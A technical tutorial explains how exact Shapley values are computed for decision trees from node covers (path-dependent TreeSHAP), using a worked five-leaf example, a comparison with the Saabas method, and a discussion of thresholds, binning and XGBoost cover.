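# Computing exact Shapley values for a decision tree from path probabilities

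## Shapley values of a prediction and what a trained tree stores

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among the players who jointly produced it. In machine learning, the players are a model's input features, and the total is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. If a model scores one person at 90 and people on average at 37, the Shapley values divide the 53-point difference among age, income and the model's other features. An exact calculation takes far too long for most kinds of model, but not for decision trees. A decision tree sends each row of data through a series of tests, such as whether age is at most 50, until the row reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Training software records how many rows went each way at every test, and exact Shapley values can be calculated from those counts without going back to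 the data.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953, and according to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, it has since become a central solution concept in cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017) used it to unify several methods of explaining predictions in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and named the result SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. A month later they published the first fast algorithm for trees in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017). They developed that algorithm with Gabriel Erion into TreeSHAP in 2018.

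### Averaging over orders of arrival

A cooperative game has a set $N$ of $M$ players. Any subset $S$ is a coalition, and a value function $v$ assigns to each coalition the amount $v(S)$ its members can obtain by themselves. A standard example has three glove owners. Ana and Ivo each have a right-hand glove, and Cleo has a left-hand one. A pair sells for 1, and a single glove is worth nothing. Then $v(S)=1$ if $S$ contains Cleo and at least one of the others, and $v(S)=0$ otherwise. The problem is to decide how much of the 1 Ana should get.

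In Shapley's procedure, players enter a room one at a time, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the value of the group already inside. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Three players can enter in six orders. Ana completes the first pair only when Cleo enters first, Ana second and Ivo last, so Ana's value is 1/6, and Ivo's is the same. Cleo completes a pair in the four orders where Cleo doesn't enter first, so Cleo's value is 4/6.

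Listing orders is wasteful, because a player's payment depends on who is already in the room and not on the sequence in which they came. Suppose the players in $S$ come before player $i$. They can arrive in $|S|!$ sequences, and the players after $i$ can arrive in $(M-|S|-1)!$ sequences, out of $M!$ orders altogether. Grouping the orders in this way gives the subset formula:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

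With three players, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other players. Ana's only non-zero term is the one with $S=\{\text{Cleo}\}$, and it contributes 1/6, as before. In general, each coalition size receives the same total weight, $1/M$, which is split equally among the coalitions of that size. The weight of a single coalition therefore varies greatly with its size. With 20 players, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/20, while a coalition of nine has a weight of about 1 in 1.8 million, because 92,378 coalitions of that size share the same 1/20.

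Four properties follow from the averaging. *Efficiency* means that the values add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. In any single order, each player's contribution is the difference between two successive coalition values, so the intermediate values cancel and the contributions add up to this total. Averaging over orders leaves the total unchanged. Game theorists usually set $v(\varnothing)=0$, but for predictions $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction and has to be subtracted. *Symmetry* means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive equal values, as Ana and Ivo do. A *null player*, whose arrival never changes a coalition's value, receives zero. *Linearity* means that if two games with the same players are added coalition by coalition, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of that player's values in the two games, and that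 multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the players' values by the same constant.

No other rule has all four properties. Shapley's own list, which the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics reproduces, has only three axioms because its version of efficiency also covers null players. It requires the members of a group $T$ to share exactly $v(T)$ among themselves whenever the players outside $T$ never affect the value of any coalition. Applying this to all the players and then to all except a null player gives the same total, so nothing is left for the null player. Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the axioms determine the Shapley value of a given game even if they are imposed only on the games one can build from it by restricting it to fewer players and then adding and subtracting the results.

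### Turning a prediction into a game

To define Shapley values for a prediction, we first need a value function $v(S)$ for sets $S$ of features. A model that takes a person's age, income and smoking status returns one number when it receives all three, and that number can serve as $v(N)$. It returns nothing when only the age is known, so we have to choose what $v(S)$ means when some features are missing. The natural choice is the prediction assigned to this person, the instance, when only the features in $S$ are known. But an ordinary decision tree cannot run with an input missing. If its first test compares age with 50 and the age is unknown, nothing determines whether to go left or right.

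Lundberg and Lee met the same obstacle with models in general, since most cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs, and they used the model's expected output given the known features. An older method, Shapley regression values, retrains the model on every subset of the features, so $v(S)$ comes from a model that never had the other features. Another option is to fill in the missing features from one or more reference rows. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026) judge that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in the Shapley family. The uniqueness theorem determines how to divide the prediction only after $v$ is chosen, so two analysts who choose different value functions can get different Shapley values for the same model and the same person, both of them exact.

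*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates the procedure with a small tree that predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and almost 0 for everyone else. The training rows are spread evenly over the four combinations of symptoms. Let $v(S)$ be the mean prediction over the rows that match the known symptoms. For a patient with both symptoms, $v(\varnothing)=20$, knowing either symptom alone gives 40, and knowing both gives 80. In either order, the first symptom adds 20 and the second adds 40, so averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of 30. Lundberg and colleagues showed this tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point increase between the symptoms. The even split was the most common answer, but this is mild support for Shapley values at best,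 since people might choose an even split without thinking about orders.

Lundberg and colleagues' better argument compares the Shapley value with an earlier method for trees by Ando Saabas, which considers features only in the order in which they are tested on the instance's path. This tree tests fever first, so the Saabas method gives fever 20 and cough 40. If the model is changed so that a cough adds 10 points with or without fever, and the new tree tests cough first, the mean prediction is 25, rises to 50 once the cough is known, and reaches 90 once the fever is known too. The Saabas method now gives cough 25 and fever 40. Cough's value has fallen by 15 points, although cough matters more to the new model. The Shapley value of cough rises from 30 to 35, and that of fever stays at 30. The Saabas method lacks the property that Lundberg and colleagues call *consistency*, which requires that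 a feature's value not fall when a change to the model makes the feature's contribution larger.

### The contents of a trained tree

Computing $v(S)$ from the tree alone means using only what the tree stores. The documentation page *Understanding the decision tree structure*, from the Python library scikit-learn, lists the contents as parallel arrays in which entry $i$ describes node $i$. For each node with a test, the arrays hold the feature, the threshold, and the IDs of the left and right children. A row goes left if its value for that feature is at most the threshold, and right otherwise. For every node, the arrays also hold a value, which at a leaf is the prediction, and the number of training rows that reached the node, as both a plain count and a weighted count. The algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues takes only the values, children, thresholds, split features and row counts as input.

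The *cover* of a node is its row count, or total row weight. A child's *path proportion* is its cover divided by its parent's cover, which is the share of the parent's rows that went to that child. The calculation uses this share as the probability of taking that branch. The model object already contains the covers, so the explainer in the Python package SHAP can work from a tree without any dataset. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) reports that this variant is the most widely used for tree ensembles.

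According to *Extreme Gradient Boosting* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025), the R manual for the tree library XGBoost, the library computes its expectations with Hessian weights, so cover is not always a count of training rows. The Hessian is the second derivative of the training loss with respect to a row's current prediction. Under squared error it is the same for every row, so the weights reduce to counts. Under the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes it equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability at that stage of training, so a row at $p=0.5$ has weight 0.25 and a row at $p=0.99$ has weight of about 0.01. With these unequal weights, "the share of training rows that went left" only loosely describes the path proportion.

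The example tree below has five leaves and 100 training rows of equal weight. The numbers are made up. Income is in thousands, and smoking is 0 for a non-smoker and 1 for a smoker.

| Node | Test | If true | If false | Cover | Path proportion into node | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | age ≤ 50 | node 2 | leaf D | 100 | – | – |
| Node 2 | income ≤ 30 | leaf A | node 3 | 60 | 60/100 | – |
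| Node 3 | age ≤ 35 | node 4 | leaf C | 45 | 45/60 | – |
| Node 4 | smoking ≤ 0.5 | leaf B | leaf E | 30 | 30/45 | – |
| Leaf A | – | – | – | 15 | 15/60 | 20 |
| Leaf B | – | – | – | 20 | 20/30 | 90 |
| Leaf C | – | – | – | 15 | 15/45 | 40 |
| Leaf D | – | – | – | 40 | 40/100 | 10 |
| Leaf E | – | – | – | 10 | 10/30 | 60 |

The instance is a non-smoker aged 30 with an income of 40. The root sends this person to node 2, the income test to node 3, the second age test to node 4 and the smoking test to leaf B, so the prediction is 90. Age comes up twice on that path, with two different thresholds, which will complicate matters later. Multiplying the path proportions on the way to leaf B gives 0.6 × 0.75 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.2, which is leaf B's share of the training rows, 20 in 100. Weighting every leaf value by such a share gives the average prediction:

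$$v(\varnothing)=\frac{15\cdot 20+20\cdot 90+15\cdot 40+40\cdot 10+10\cdot 60}{100}=37$$

By efficiency, the values of age, income and smoking must add up to 90 − 37 = 53. For age, the subset formula becomes

$$\begin{aligned}\phi_{\text{age}}={}&\tfrac13\bigl[v(\text{age})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac16\bigl[v(\text{age, income})-v(\text{income})\bigr]\\&+\tfrac16\bigl[v(\text{age, smoking})-v(\text{smoking})\bigr]+\tfrac13\bigl[v(\text{all three})-v(\text{income, smoking})\bigr]\end{aligned}$$

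Two of the eight values in it are known so far, 37 for the empty coalition and 90 for the coalition of all three features. Computing the other six requires a rule for handling a test on a feature whose value is unknown, which a short recursion over the tree provides.

### Sums of trees and raw scores

Trees are usually deployed in ensembles. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, and gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost and LightGBM, adds them up. Because Shapley values are linear, those of an ensemble can be found by computing each tree's values separately and adding them feature by feature, then dividing by the number of trees for a forest. This requires the ensemble's $v(S)$ to be the sum, or average for a forest, of the trees' $v(S)$ for every coalition. If $v(S)$ is an expected output, this holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. If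 $v(S)$ comes from path proportions, each tree uses its own covers, and the ensemble's $v(S)$ is defined as the sum or average.

The trees in a boosted classifier add up to a raw score, the log-odds of the positive class, which a logistic function then converts to the probability that most users look at. Because this function is not linear, the additivity does not extend to the probability, so SHAP explains the log-odds by default for XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers. According to the SHAP documentation, the sum of the values needs the logistic transformation before it is compared with a predicted probability. This transformation works for the total but not for the separate contributions. A contribution of +1 in log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. The forests in scikit-learn average probabilities directly, so their Shapley values are already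 on the probability scale. When there are more than two classes, XGBoost grows separate trees for each class, according to its documentation page *Prediction*, and each class has its own score to explain.

### The cost of enumerating coalitions

The subset formula needs $v(S)$ for all $2^M$ coalitions, which means eight for the example tree, just over a million for 20 features, and about $1.3\times10^{30}$ for 100. Each evaluation may visit every leaf of every tree, so Lundberg and colleagues give the direct method's running time as $O(TL2^M)$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each. A general shortcut is unlikely. Wettenstein and colleagues point out that for certain games and models the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a problem like satisfiability, where even finding one solution is thought to be intractable. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*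 (2026) observes that exact values are generally feasible only if the model has some structure to exploit, as linear models, Gaussian processes and trees do. If one can only query the model, one usually estimates the values from a sample of coalitions.

Whether an input reaches a given leaf of a tree depends only on the features tested on the path to that leaf. In a tree of depth six, each path tests at most six features, even if the dataset has a hundred columns, so for any one leaf the $2^{100}$ coalitions fall into at most 64 groups. TreeSHAP avoids listing even those groups.

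## Predicting with some features unknown

The EXPVALUE procedure, which Lundberg and colleagues set out in 2018, computes $v(S)$ by moving down the tree from the root. It follows the instance's branch when a node tests a known feature, and takes both branches when the feature is unknown, weighting each by its path proportion. The resulting $v(S)$ is the *path-dependent value function*.

### The recursion

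Fix an instance and a coalition $S$. Let $g(j)$ be the prediction the instance would get if it started at node $j$, and let $p_{\text{left}}$ and $p_{\text{right}}$ be the path proportions of that node's children. Then

$$g(j)=\begin{cases}\text{value of } j & \text{if } j \text{ is a leaf}\\[2pt] g(\text{the child the instance goes to}) & \text{if } S \text{ contains the feature tested at } j\\[2pt] p_{\text{left}}\,g(\text{left child})+p_{\text{right}}\,g(\text{right child}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

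and $v(S)=g(\text{root})$. In this form, averages travel up from the leaves. The 2018 version carries a weight down from the root instead, which gives the same total:

```
function G(node, w):
    if node is a leaf:
        return w * value[node]
    if feature[node] is in S:
        if x[feature[node]] <= threshold[node]:
            return G(left[node], w)
        else:
            return G(right[node], w)
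    return G(left[node],  w * cover[left[node]]  / cover[node])
         + G(right[node], w * cover[right[node]] / cover[node])

v(S) = G(root, 1)
```

The weight `w` starts at 1, and a leaf returns its value times the weight that reaches it. At a test on a known feature, all the weight goes to one child, and the other child's subtree is ignored. At a test on an unknown feature, the function calls itself on both children and divides the weight between them in proportion to their covers. Each split preserves the total weight, so the weights at the leaves add up to 1 and $v(S)$ is a weighted average of leaf values.

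An unknown feature is different from a value missing in the data. For each test, XGBoost stores a third pointer, to the node that receives rows with a missing value. The sample implementation of TreeSHAP in SHAP's documentation can follow that single branch when the instance lacks the value. Income can therefore be in the coalition even for a person who never reported it, and we then know that the value is absent. If income is outside the coalition, the recursion takes both branches, whether or not the person reported it.

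### All eight coalitions of the example tree

The instance is a non-smoker aged 30 with an income of 40. Suppose that only the age is known. The root tests age, so the full weight of 1 goes to node 2. Node 2 tests income, which is unknown, so 15/60 of the weight goes to leaf A and 45/60 to node 3. Node 3 tests age again, and all of its 0.75 goes to node 4, because 30 is at most 35. Node 4 tests smoking, which is unknown, so two thirds of the 0.75 goes to leaf B and one third to leaf E. Leaves C and D receive nothing:

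$$v(\text{age})=0.25\cdot 20+0.5\cdot 90+0.25\cdot 60=65$$

Now suppose that only the income is known. The root divides the weight into 0.6 for node 2 and 0.4 for leaf D. An income of 40 is above 30, so node 2 passes its 0.6 to node 3, and leaf A receives nothing. At node 3 the age is still unknown. Two thirds of the 0.6 goes to node 4 and one third to leaf C, which makes 0.4 and 0.2. Node 4 divides its 0.4 between leaf B, with 4/15, and leaf E, with 2/15:

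$$v(\text{income})=\tfrac{4}{15}\cdot 90+0.2\cdot 40+0.4\cdot 10+\tfrac{2}{15}\cdot 60=44$$

The other six coalitions work the same way. The table gives the weight reaching each leaf, with the leaf's value in brackets.

| Known features | A (20) | B (90) | C (40) | D (10) | E (60) | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 37 |
| age | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 65 |
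| income | 0 | 4/15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2/15 | 44 |
| smoking | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0 | 40 |
| age, income | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 80 |
| age, smoking | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72.5 |
| income, smoking | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 48 |
| all three | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The Shapley formula needs only differences between these values. The column headings give their weights.

| Feature | Arrives first (1/3) | Second (1/6 each) | Last (1/3) | Shapley value |
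|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 28 | 36 after income, 32.5 after smoking | 42 | 34.75 |
| Income | 7 | 15 after age, 8 after smoking | 17.5 | 12 |
| Smoking | 3 | 7.5 after age, 4 after income | 10 | 6.25 |

The three values add up to 53, as efficiency requires.

Smoking status adds 3 points to the prediction when it is the first feature known and 10 when it is the last. The tree tests smoking only at node 4, where knowing that the person doesn't smoke raises the average from 80 to 90. The prediction therefore rises by 10 points times the weight that reaches node 4. That weight is 0.3 when nothing else is known, 0.4 when only income is known, 0.75 when only age is known, and 1 when both are known. The Shapley-weighted average of these four values is 0.625, so the Shapley value of smoking is 10 × 0.625 = 6.25.

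This direct method runs in $O(TL2^M)$ time, so it is practical only for a small number of features. With 20 features and 1,000 trees of 64 leaves each, explaining one prediction takes up to 67 billion leaf visits, and each additional feature doubles that number. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) gives the running time for explaining all $M$ features as $O(TLM2^M)$, which has an extra factor of $M$. Storing each $v(S)$ avoids repeating the traversals for every feature but requires keeping $2^M$ numbers in memory. A feature that a tree never tests cannot change that tree's $v(S)$, so it is a null player in the tree's game and the enumeration for that tree can omit it.

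The brute-force method is still useful for checking faster ones. TreeSHAP computes the same Shapley values in polynomial time, and Lundberg and colleagues validated their code by comparing its results with brute-force results on thousands of random models and datasets with fewer than 15 features.

### Earlier uses of the rule

The rule for unknown features is much older than its use in Shapley values. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, used it to classify objects whose attributes were partly missing. Each object carries a token of some value. At a test on a missing attribute, every branch receives a share of the token proportional to how often the training objects had the corresponding value. Later tests on missing attributes divide the shares further. The classifier then adds up the shares at the leaves of each class and chooses the class with the larger total. Quinlan tried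 this on 551 objects with 39 attributes, deleting values at random from both the training objects and the objects to be classified. With a tenth of the values missing, the tree still classified nearly 90% of the objects correctly.

Quinlan's later tree-growing program, the widely used C4.5 (1993), works in a similar way. It splits an incomplete case into weighted pseudo-instances and sends one down each branch, as Saar-Tsechansky and Provost (2007) describe in *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models*. If several values are missing, the weights multiply. The final probability of a class is the weighted average of its frequency at the leaves the pseudo-instances reach. This is the EXPVALUE recursion with class frequencies as leaf values, and Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out the similarity in *Linear TreeShap*.

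Saar-Tsechansky and Provost also tested the rule's accuracy. On 15 datasets, they removed from the test cases the features that the tree tested in its top two levels, then compared C4.5's rule with a new tree trained on only the remaining features. The new tree was more accurate on 13 of the datasets. So if the aim were to predict the outcome from partial information, $v(S)$ would usually not be the best available prediction.

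This matters less for an explanation, because the aim is to divide up the existing tree's prediction, and a newly trained tree is a different model.

The closest ancestor of EXPVALUE is in *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001), which developed gradient boosting. Friedman wanted to plot partial dependence, which is how a model's average output changes with one or two chosen features. Computing one point of such a plot directly means running the model on every training row with the chosen features set to fixed values. For trees, Friedman replaced this with a weighted traversal that starts with a weight of 1. At a test on a chosen feature, the traversal follows the branch that matches the feature's value and leaves the weight unchanged. At any other test, it visits both children and multiplies the weight for each child by the fraction of training observations that went there. If the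 chosen features are the coalition and their values come from the instance, this traversal is EXPVALUE. Friedman considered sets of one or two features the most useful for plotting, whereas computing Shapley values requires every set.

Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) write in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that they know of no earlier algorithm that uses a tree's structure to compute partial dependence. They note that path-dependent TreeSHAP, which XGBoost and LightGBM use, relies on the same approximation. Friedman used it to estimate an average over the other features' overall distribution, while Lundberg and colleagues used it to estimate an average given the known features. These averages can differ when features depend on one another.

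### What each library stores as cover

Path proportions are ratios of covers, so they depend on what the training library counted. For scikit-learn forests, SHAP's sample implementation reads the weighted row count of each node, so the proportions are plain shares of rows only when all rows have equal weight. Suppose each smoker in the example counted three times, and the tree and its leaf values stayed the same. The ten smokers at node 4 would then have a cover of 30, against 20 for the non-smokers. The path proportion of leaf E would rise from 1/3 to 0.6, and the average at node 4 would fall from 80 to 72.

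LightGBM's table of a trained model lists the number of observations at each internal node and leaf. XGBoost's documentation describes its stored cover as a "metric related to the number of observations", but it is the sum of the rows' Hessian weights. In the Stack Overflow question *How is xgboost cover calculated*, dataShrimp asked why a classifier trained on 6,513 rows had a cover of 1,628.25 at the root of its first tree. T. Scharf answered that every row starts with a predicted probability of 0.5 and so has a weight of 0.25, which gives a total of 6,513 × 0.25 = 1,628.25. By the second tree, the predicted probabilities for most rows had moved closer to 0 or 1, which reduced the total cover of the same rows to 788.85.

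In the first tree, the constant 0.25 cancels in the ratio of two covers, so the path proportions equal the shares of rows. In later trees, the two can differ widely. Suppose 60 rows go left at a test and 40 go right, as at the root of the example tree. If the 60 have predicted probabilities of 0.5 and the 40 have probabilities of 0.9, the covers are 15 and 3.6, so the left branch's path proportion is 0.81 instead of 0.6. The Shapley values still add up to the prediction minus $v(\varnothing)$, but $v(\varnothing)$ is now an average in which rows with uncertain predictions get more weight.

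Very confident predictions could in principle reduce a node's cover to zero, and the recursion would then divide by zero. XGBoost's logistic loss code, quoted in the forum thread *Understanding the XGBoost LogisticRegression Gradients*, prevents this by setting a minimum of $10^{-16}$ for each row's second derivative.

### The Saabas method and its single order

When no feature is known, $g(j)$ is the average prediction of the training rows that reached node $j$. Along the path of the example instance, these averages are 37 at the root, 55 at node 2, 66.67 at node 3, 80 at node 4 and 90 at leaf B. The Saabas method credits each change to the feature tested just before it. Age receives 18 at the root and 13.33 at node 3, for a total of 31.33. Income receives 11.67 and smoking receives 10, so the three totals also add up to 53.

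The method takes very little computation, since it needs only one pass down one path and no coalitions. The Python library ELI5 explains XGBoost predictions with an approach based on ideas from Saabas's blog. But the result depends on where each test is in the tree. Smoking gets the full 10 points because it comes last on the path, after the tests on age and income have brought the person to node 4. Smoking's Shapley value is only 6.25 because it averages over all orders, including those in which smoking comes earlier and adds only 3, 4 or 7.5 points.

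Lundberg and colleagues found the same bias in trees that represent an AND of several features, where all the features matter equally. Suppose a tree predicts 80 if three independent yes-or-no features are all yes and 0 otherwise, with each feature yes for half the rows. The average predictions along the all-yes path are 10, 20, 40 and 80. The Saabas method assigns 10 to the first feature tested, 20 to the second and 40 to the third, while each Shapley value is 23.33. They consider this especially troubling because training usually places the most important features near the root, where the Saabas method gives them the least credit.

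The position of a test also explains why cough's Saabas value fell in the fever-and-cough example. The change to the model raises cough's contribution by 5 points in either order, from 20 to 25 if cough is added before fever and from 40 to 45 if it is added after. But the first tree tests fever first and the second tests cough first, so cough's Saabas value drops from 40 to 25.

The answers of the 34 people who divided the credit in the first model are some further evidence against the Saabas method. The most common choice was an even split. The next was to give more to fever, which the tree tests first, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does. However, Lundberg and colleagues showed them only the first model, so the study did not test whether people object to the inconsistency. In their 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues compared explanation methods with people's consensus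 answers in 12 scenarios based on simple models. The Shapley-based methods agreed with people in all 12, and the Saabas method did not.

Lundberg and colleagues proved that the bias disappears, making Saabas values equal to SHAP values, in the limit of infinitely many fully grown trees with randomly chosen tests, provided that all features are binary. Each path then tests the features in a random order, so averaging over the trees amounts to averaging over feature orders. Real ensembles are finite, and their trees are usually shallow with greedily chosen tests, so the theorem doesn't justify using the Saabas method on them. It does help explain why Saabas values came closer to Shapley values in the 2019 experiments as the number of trees grew.

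The restriction to binary features also matters for the Saabas method, which Lundberg and colleagues describe as the Shapley calculation for a single order of the features, the order in which the path tests them. In the example tree, that order is age, income, smoking, and the coalition values along it are 37, 65, 80 and 90. The contributions are therefore 28 for age, 15 for income and 10 for smoking, whereas the Saabas method gave 31.33, 11.67 and 10 from the node averages. The two calculations disagree because the tree tests age twice. The average of 55 at node 2 reflects only that the person is at most 50. In $v(\text{age})=65$ the exact age is known, so the recursion also follows the instance at the second age test, where the threshold is 35. A second test of a binary feature adds no information, so this disagreement cannot arise when the features are binary.

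## What split thresholds contribute to the calculation

A threshold affects the calculation in two ways. If the tested feature is in the coalition, the recursion compares the instance's value with the threshold to choose a branch. If the feature is unknown, the recursion does not use the threshold directly. It uses the path proportions, which the threshold set during training by splitting the training rows. The tree stores thresholds and covers separately, so changing a threshold after training does not change the covers. For example, if someone changed the threshold at node 3 of the example tree from 35 to 45 by hand, the covers below the node would still be 30 and 15, and $v(\varnothing)$ would still be 37.

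The distance between an instance's feature value and the threshold doesn't affect the Shapley values. A person a month short of 35 and a 20-year-old both pass the test at node 3, so they get the same Shapley values if they have the same income and smoking status.

### Constant values and sudden jumps

Suppose the example instance, a non-smoker with an income of 40, is aged 40 instead of 30. This person still passes the first age test but fails the second and ends at leaf C, so the prediction falls from 90 to 40. The four coalitions without age keep their values of 37, 44, 40 and 48. The other four change:

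| Known features | v(S) at age 30 | v(S) at age 40 |
|---|---|---|
| age | 65 | 35 |
| age, income | 80 | 40 |
| age, smoking | 72.5 | 35 |
| all three | 90 | 40 |

The Shapley value of age is now

$$\phi_{\text{age}}=\tfrac13(35-37)+\tfrac16(40-44)+\tfrac16(35-40)+\tfrac13(40-48)=-4.83$$

Repeating the calculation for the other features, and for people over 50, gives three sets of values:

| Age of the instance | Prediction | Age | Income | Smoking |
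|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 35 | 90 | 34.75 | 12 | 6.25 |
| over 35, up to 50 | 40 | −4.83 | 6.17 | 1.67 |
| over 50 | 10 | −32.33 | 3.67 | 1.67 |

Within each row, the exact age makes no difference. At a border between rows, all three Shapley values can jump, including those of features that stayed the same. Income's Shapley value halves from the first row to the second because passing the income test in the second row leads to a prediction of at most 40.

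The example tree has two thresholds for age and one each for income and smoking, which divide the inputs into a grid of 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* that path-dependent Shapley values are constant on each cell. The cells can be smaller than the leaf regions, so Shapley values can differ within a leaf. Everyone over 50 reaches leaf D and gets a prediction of 10, but for a 60-year-old non-smoker, the Shapley value of income is 3.67 if the income is 40 and −11 if it is 25. When age is unknown, 60% of the weight goes to node 2, where an income of 25 leads to leaf A and its low prediction of 20. The library CatBoost avoids such differences by growing trees that apply the same test to every node on a level. Filom and colleagues point out that the leaf regions of these trees already form the full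 grid, so two people at the same leaf always have the same Shapley values.

In an ensemble, the thresholds of all the trees contribute to the grid. With the other features held fixed, age's Shapley value is then a step function of age, which may have hundreds of steps and look like a smooth curve when plotted.

### Credit for tests off the path

The 40-year-old never reaches the smoking test at node 4, but smoking still has a Shapley value of 1.67. Once age is known, the weight at node 4 is zero and smoking adds nothing. If age is unknown, smoking adds 3 points when it is added first and 4 when it is added after income, the same as for the 30-year-old. Weighting these amounts by 1/3 and 1/6 and adding them gives 1.67. The Saabas method would assign smoking a value of zero because node 4 isn't on this person's path.

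Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, regard credit for features the model ignores as a limitation. They consider a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 5 is at most zero, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. If the features are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, feature 3 receives a quarter of its full term when feature 5 is negative, although the model then ignores feature 3. This is because feature 3 comes before feature 5 in half of all orders, and in those orders the still unknown feature 5 is positive with probability 1/2. They conclude that Shapley values are not truly local explanations.

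The Shapley values explain the difference between a prediction and the average of 37, which includes the smokers and non-smokers at node 4. They can mislead anyone who reads them as a list of the tests that produced the prediction. The path already provides that list.

### Rescaling a feature and moving a threshold

Replacing every age and both age thresholds with their logarithms doesn't change the result of any test, so the covers and all the Shapley values also stay the same. The same is true of any strictly increasing transformation. Amoukou and colleagues prove a similar invariance for Shapley values based on true conditional expectations, provided that the model is rewritten to match the transformed features.

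Retraining on the transformed data is slightly different. A tree learner uses a threshold only to divide the training rows, so only the number of rows below it matters. *ArborEnum* (2026), which concerns sets of near-optimal trees, uses the fact that every threshold is equivalent on the training data to a rank in the sorted values. The learner still has to choose a number between two neighbouring values. C4.5 evaluates the midpoint, as Quinlan describes in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*, but transforming the midpoint generally doesn't give the midpoint of the transformed values.

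In *Splitting matters*, Galili and Meilijson (2016) give an example with training values 1, 2 and 10 and a split between 2 and 10. The midpoint is 6. If the values are squared, the midpoint of 4 and 100 is 52, or about 7.2 on the original scale. So a new row with the value 7 goes right in the first tree and left in the second, although both trees divide the training rows in the same way. They found that many R packages, including rpart and randomForest, used midpoints, while xgboost and ranger used the lower edge of the gap, a choice that a monotone transformation doesn't affect.

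The same thing can happen in the example tree. Suppose that, among the 45 rows at node 3, the closest ages on either side of the split are 33 and 37. Moving the threshold from 35 to 33.5 changes no path proportion. But a new 34-year-old non-smoker with an income of 40 now fails the test, and age's Shapley value drops from 34.75 to −4.83. The change can also affect a training row that never reached node 3. A 34-year-old with an income of 25 stopped at leaf A, but the recursion takes this person to node 3 when age is known and income is not.

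Where a threshold falls between two neighboring training values matters more often when the gap between them is wide. In a model with one uniformly distributed feature, Galili and Meilijson calculated that a split based on 10 rows sends about 4% of new rows to the wrong side with the midpoint rule and 9% with the edge rule. With 100 rows, the figures are about 0.4% and 0.9%. Errors are therefore most likely at splits deep in a tree, where few rows remain.

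Unlike rescaling, binning can change the Shapley values, because it gives different feature values the same code. If the ages from 30 to 44 all become 37, the 30-year-old in the example crosses the threshold at node 3 and gets the 40-year-old's Shapley values. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) put ages into 12 bins without changing the model, and for one person age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. They warn that a lender could choose bins to hide its reliance on age.

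Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, binned the ages of 120 people before passing them to a fixed random forest. Depending on the bins, the predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of them. For 45% to 94%, the class stayed the same but age's Shapley value changed by more than it normally would between runs of the estimator. Patel's estimator fills in unknown features from background rows, so binning altered those rows too. With path proportions, the covers of a fixed tree don't change, and binning affects the result only if it moves the person's age across a split threshold.

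### Several tests on one feature

The path to leaf C requires an age of at most 50 and then an age above 35, which is equivalent to a single test for the interval (35, 50]. The two age tests on the path to leaf B reduce to one, an age of at most 35. *GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) merges tests in this way to simplify the calculation for graphics processors. It stores each path as a list of distinct features, each with a lower bound, an upper bound and the probability of following the path when that feature is unknown.

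When age is known, the instance either lies in the interval or doesn't. A 60-year-old passes the "above 35" test but fails the "at most 50" test, so leaf C gets no weight. When age is unknown, the probability is the product of the path proportions at the two tests. For leaf C, this is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. This product isn't necessarily the share of training rows with ages in the interval, because the second proportion is based only on people with incomes above 30.

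TreeSHAP instead deals with repeated features as it descends the tree, by undoing the earlier test and combining it with the new one.

### Missing values and ties

XGBoost learns each node's default branch for missing values from the training data. It evaluates each candidate split twice, once sending all rows that lack the value right and once sending them all left, and keeps the better arrangement (Chen and Guestrin, 2016, *XGBoost*). These rows count towards the cover of the branch they take, so they also affect the path proportions.

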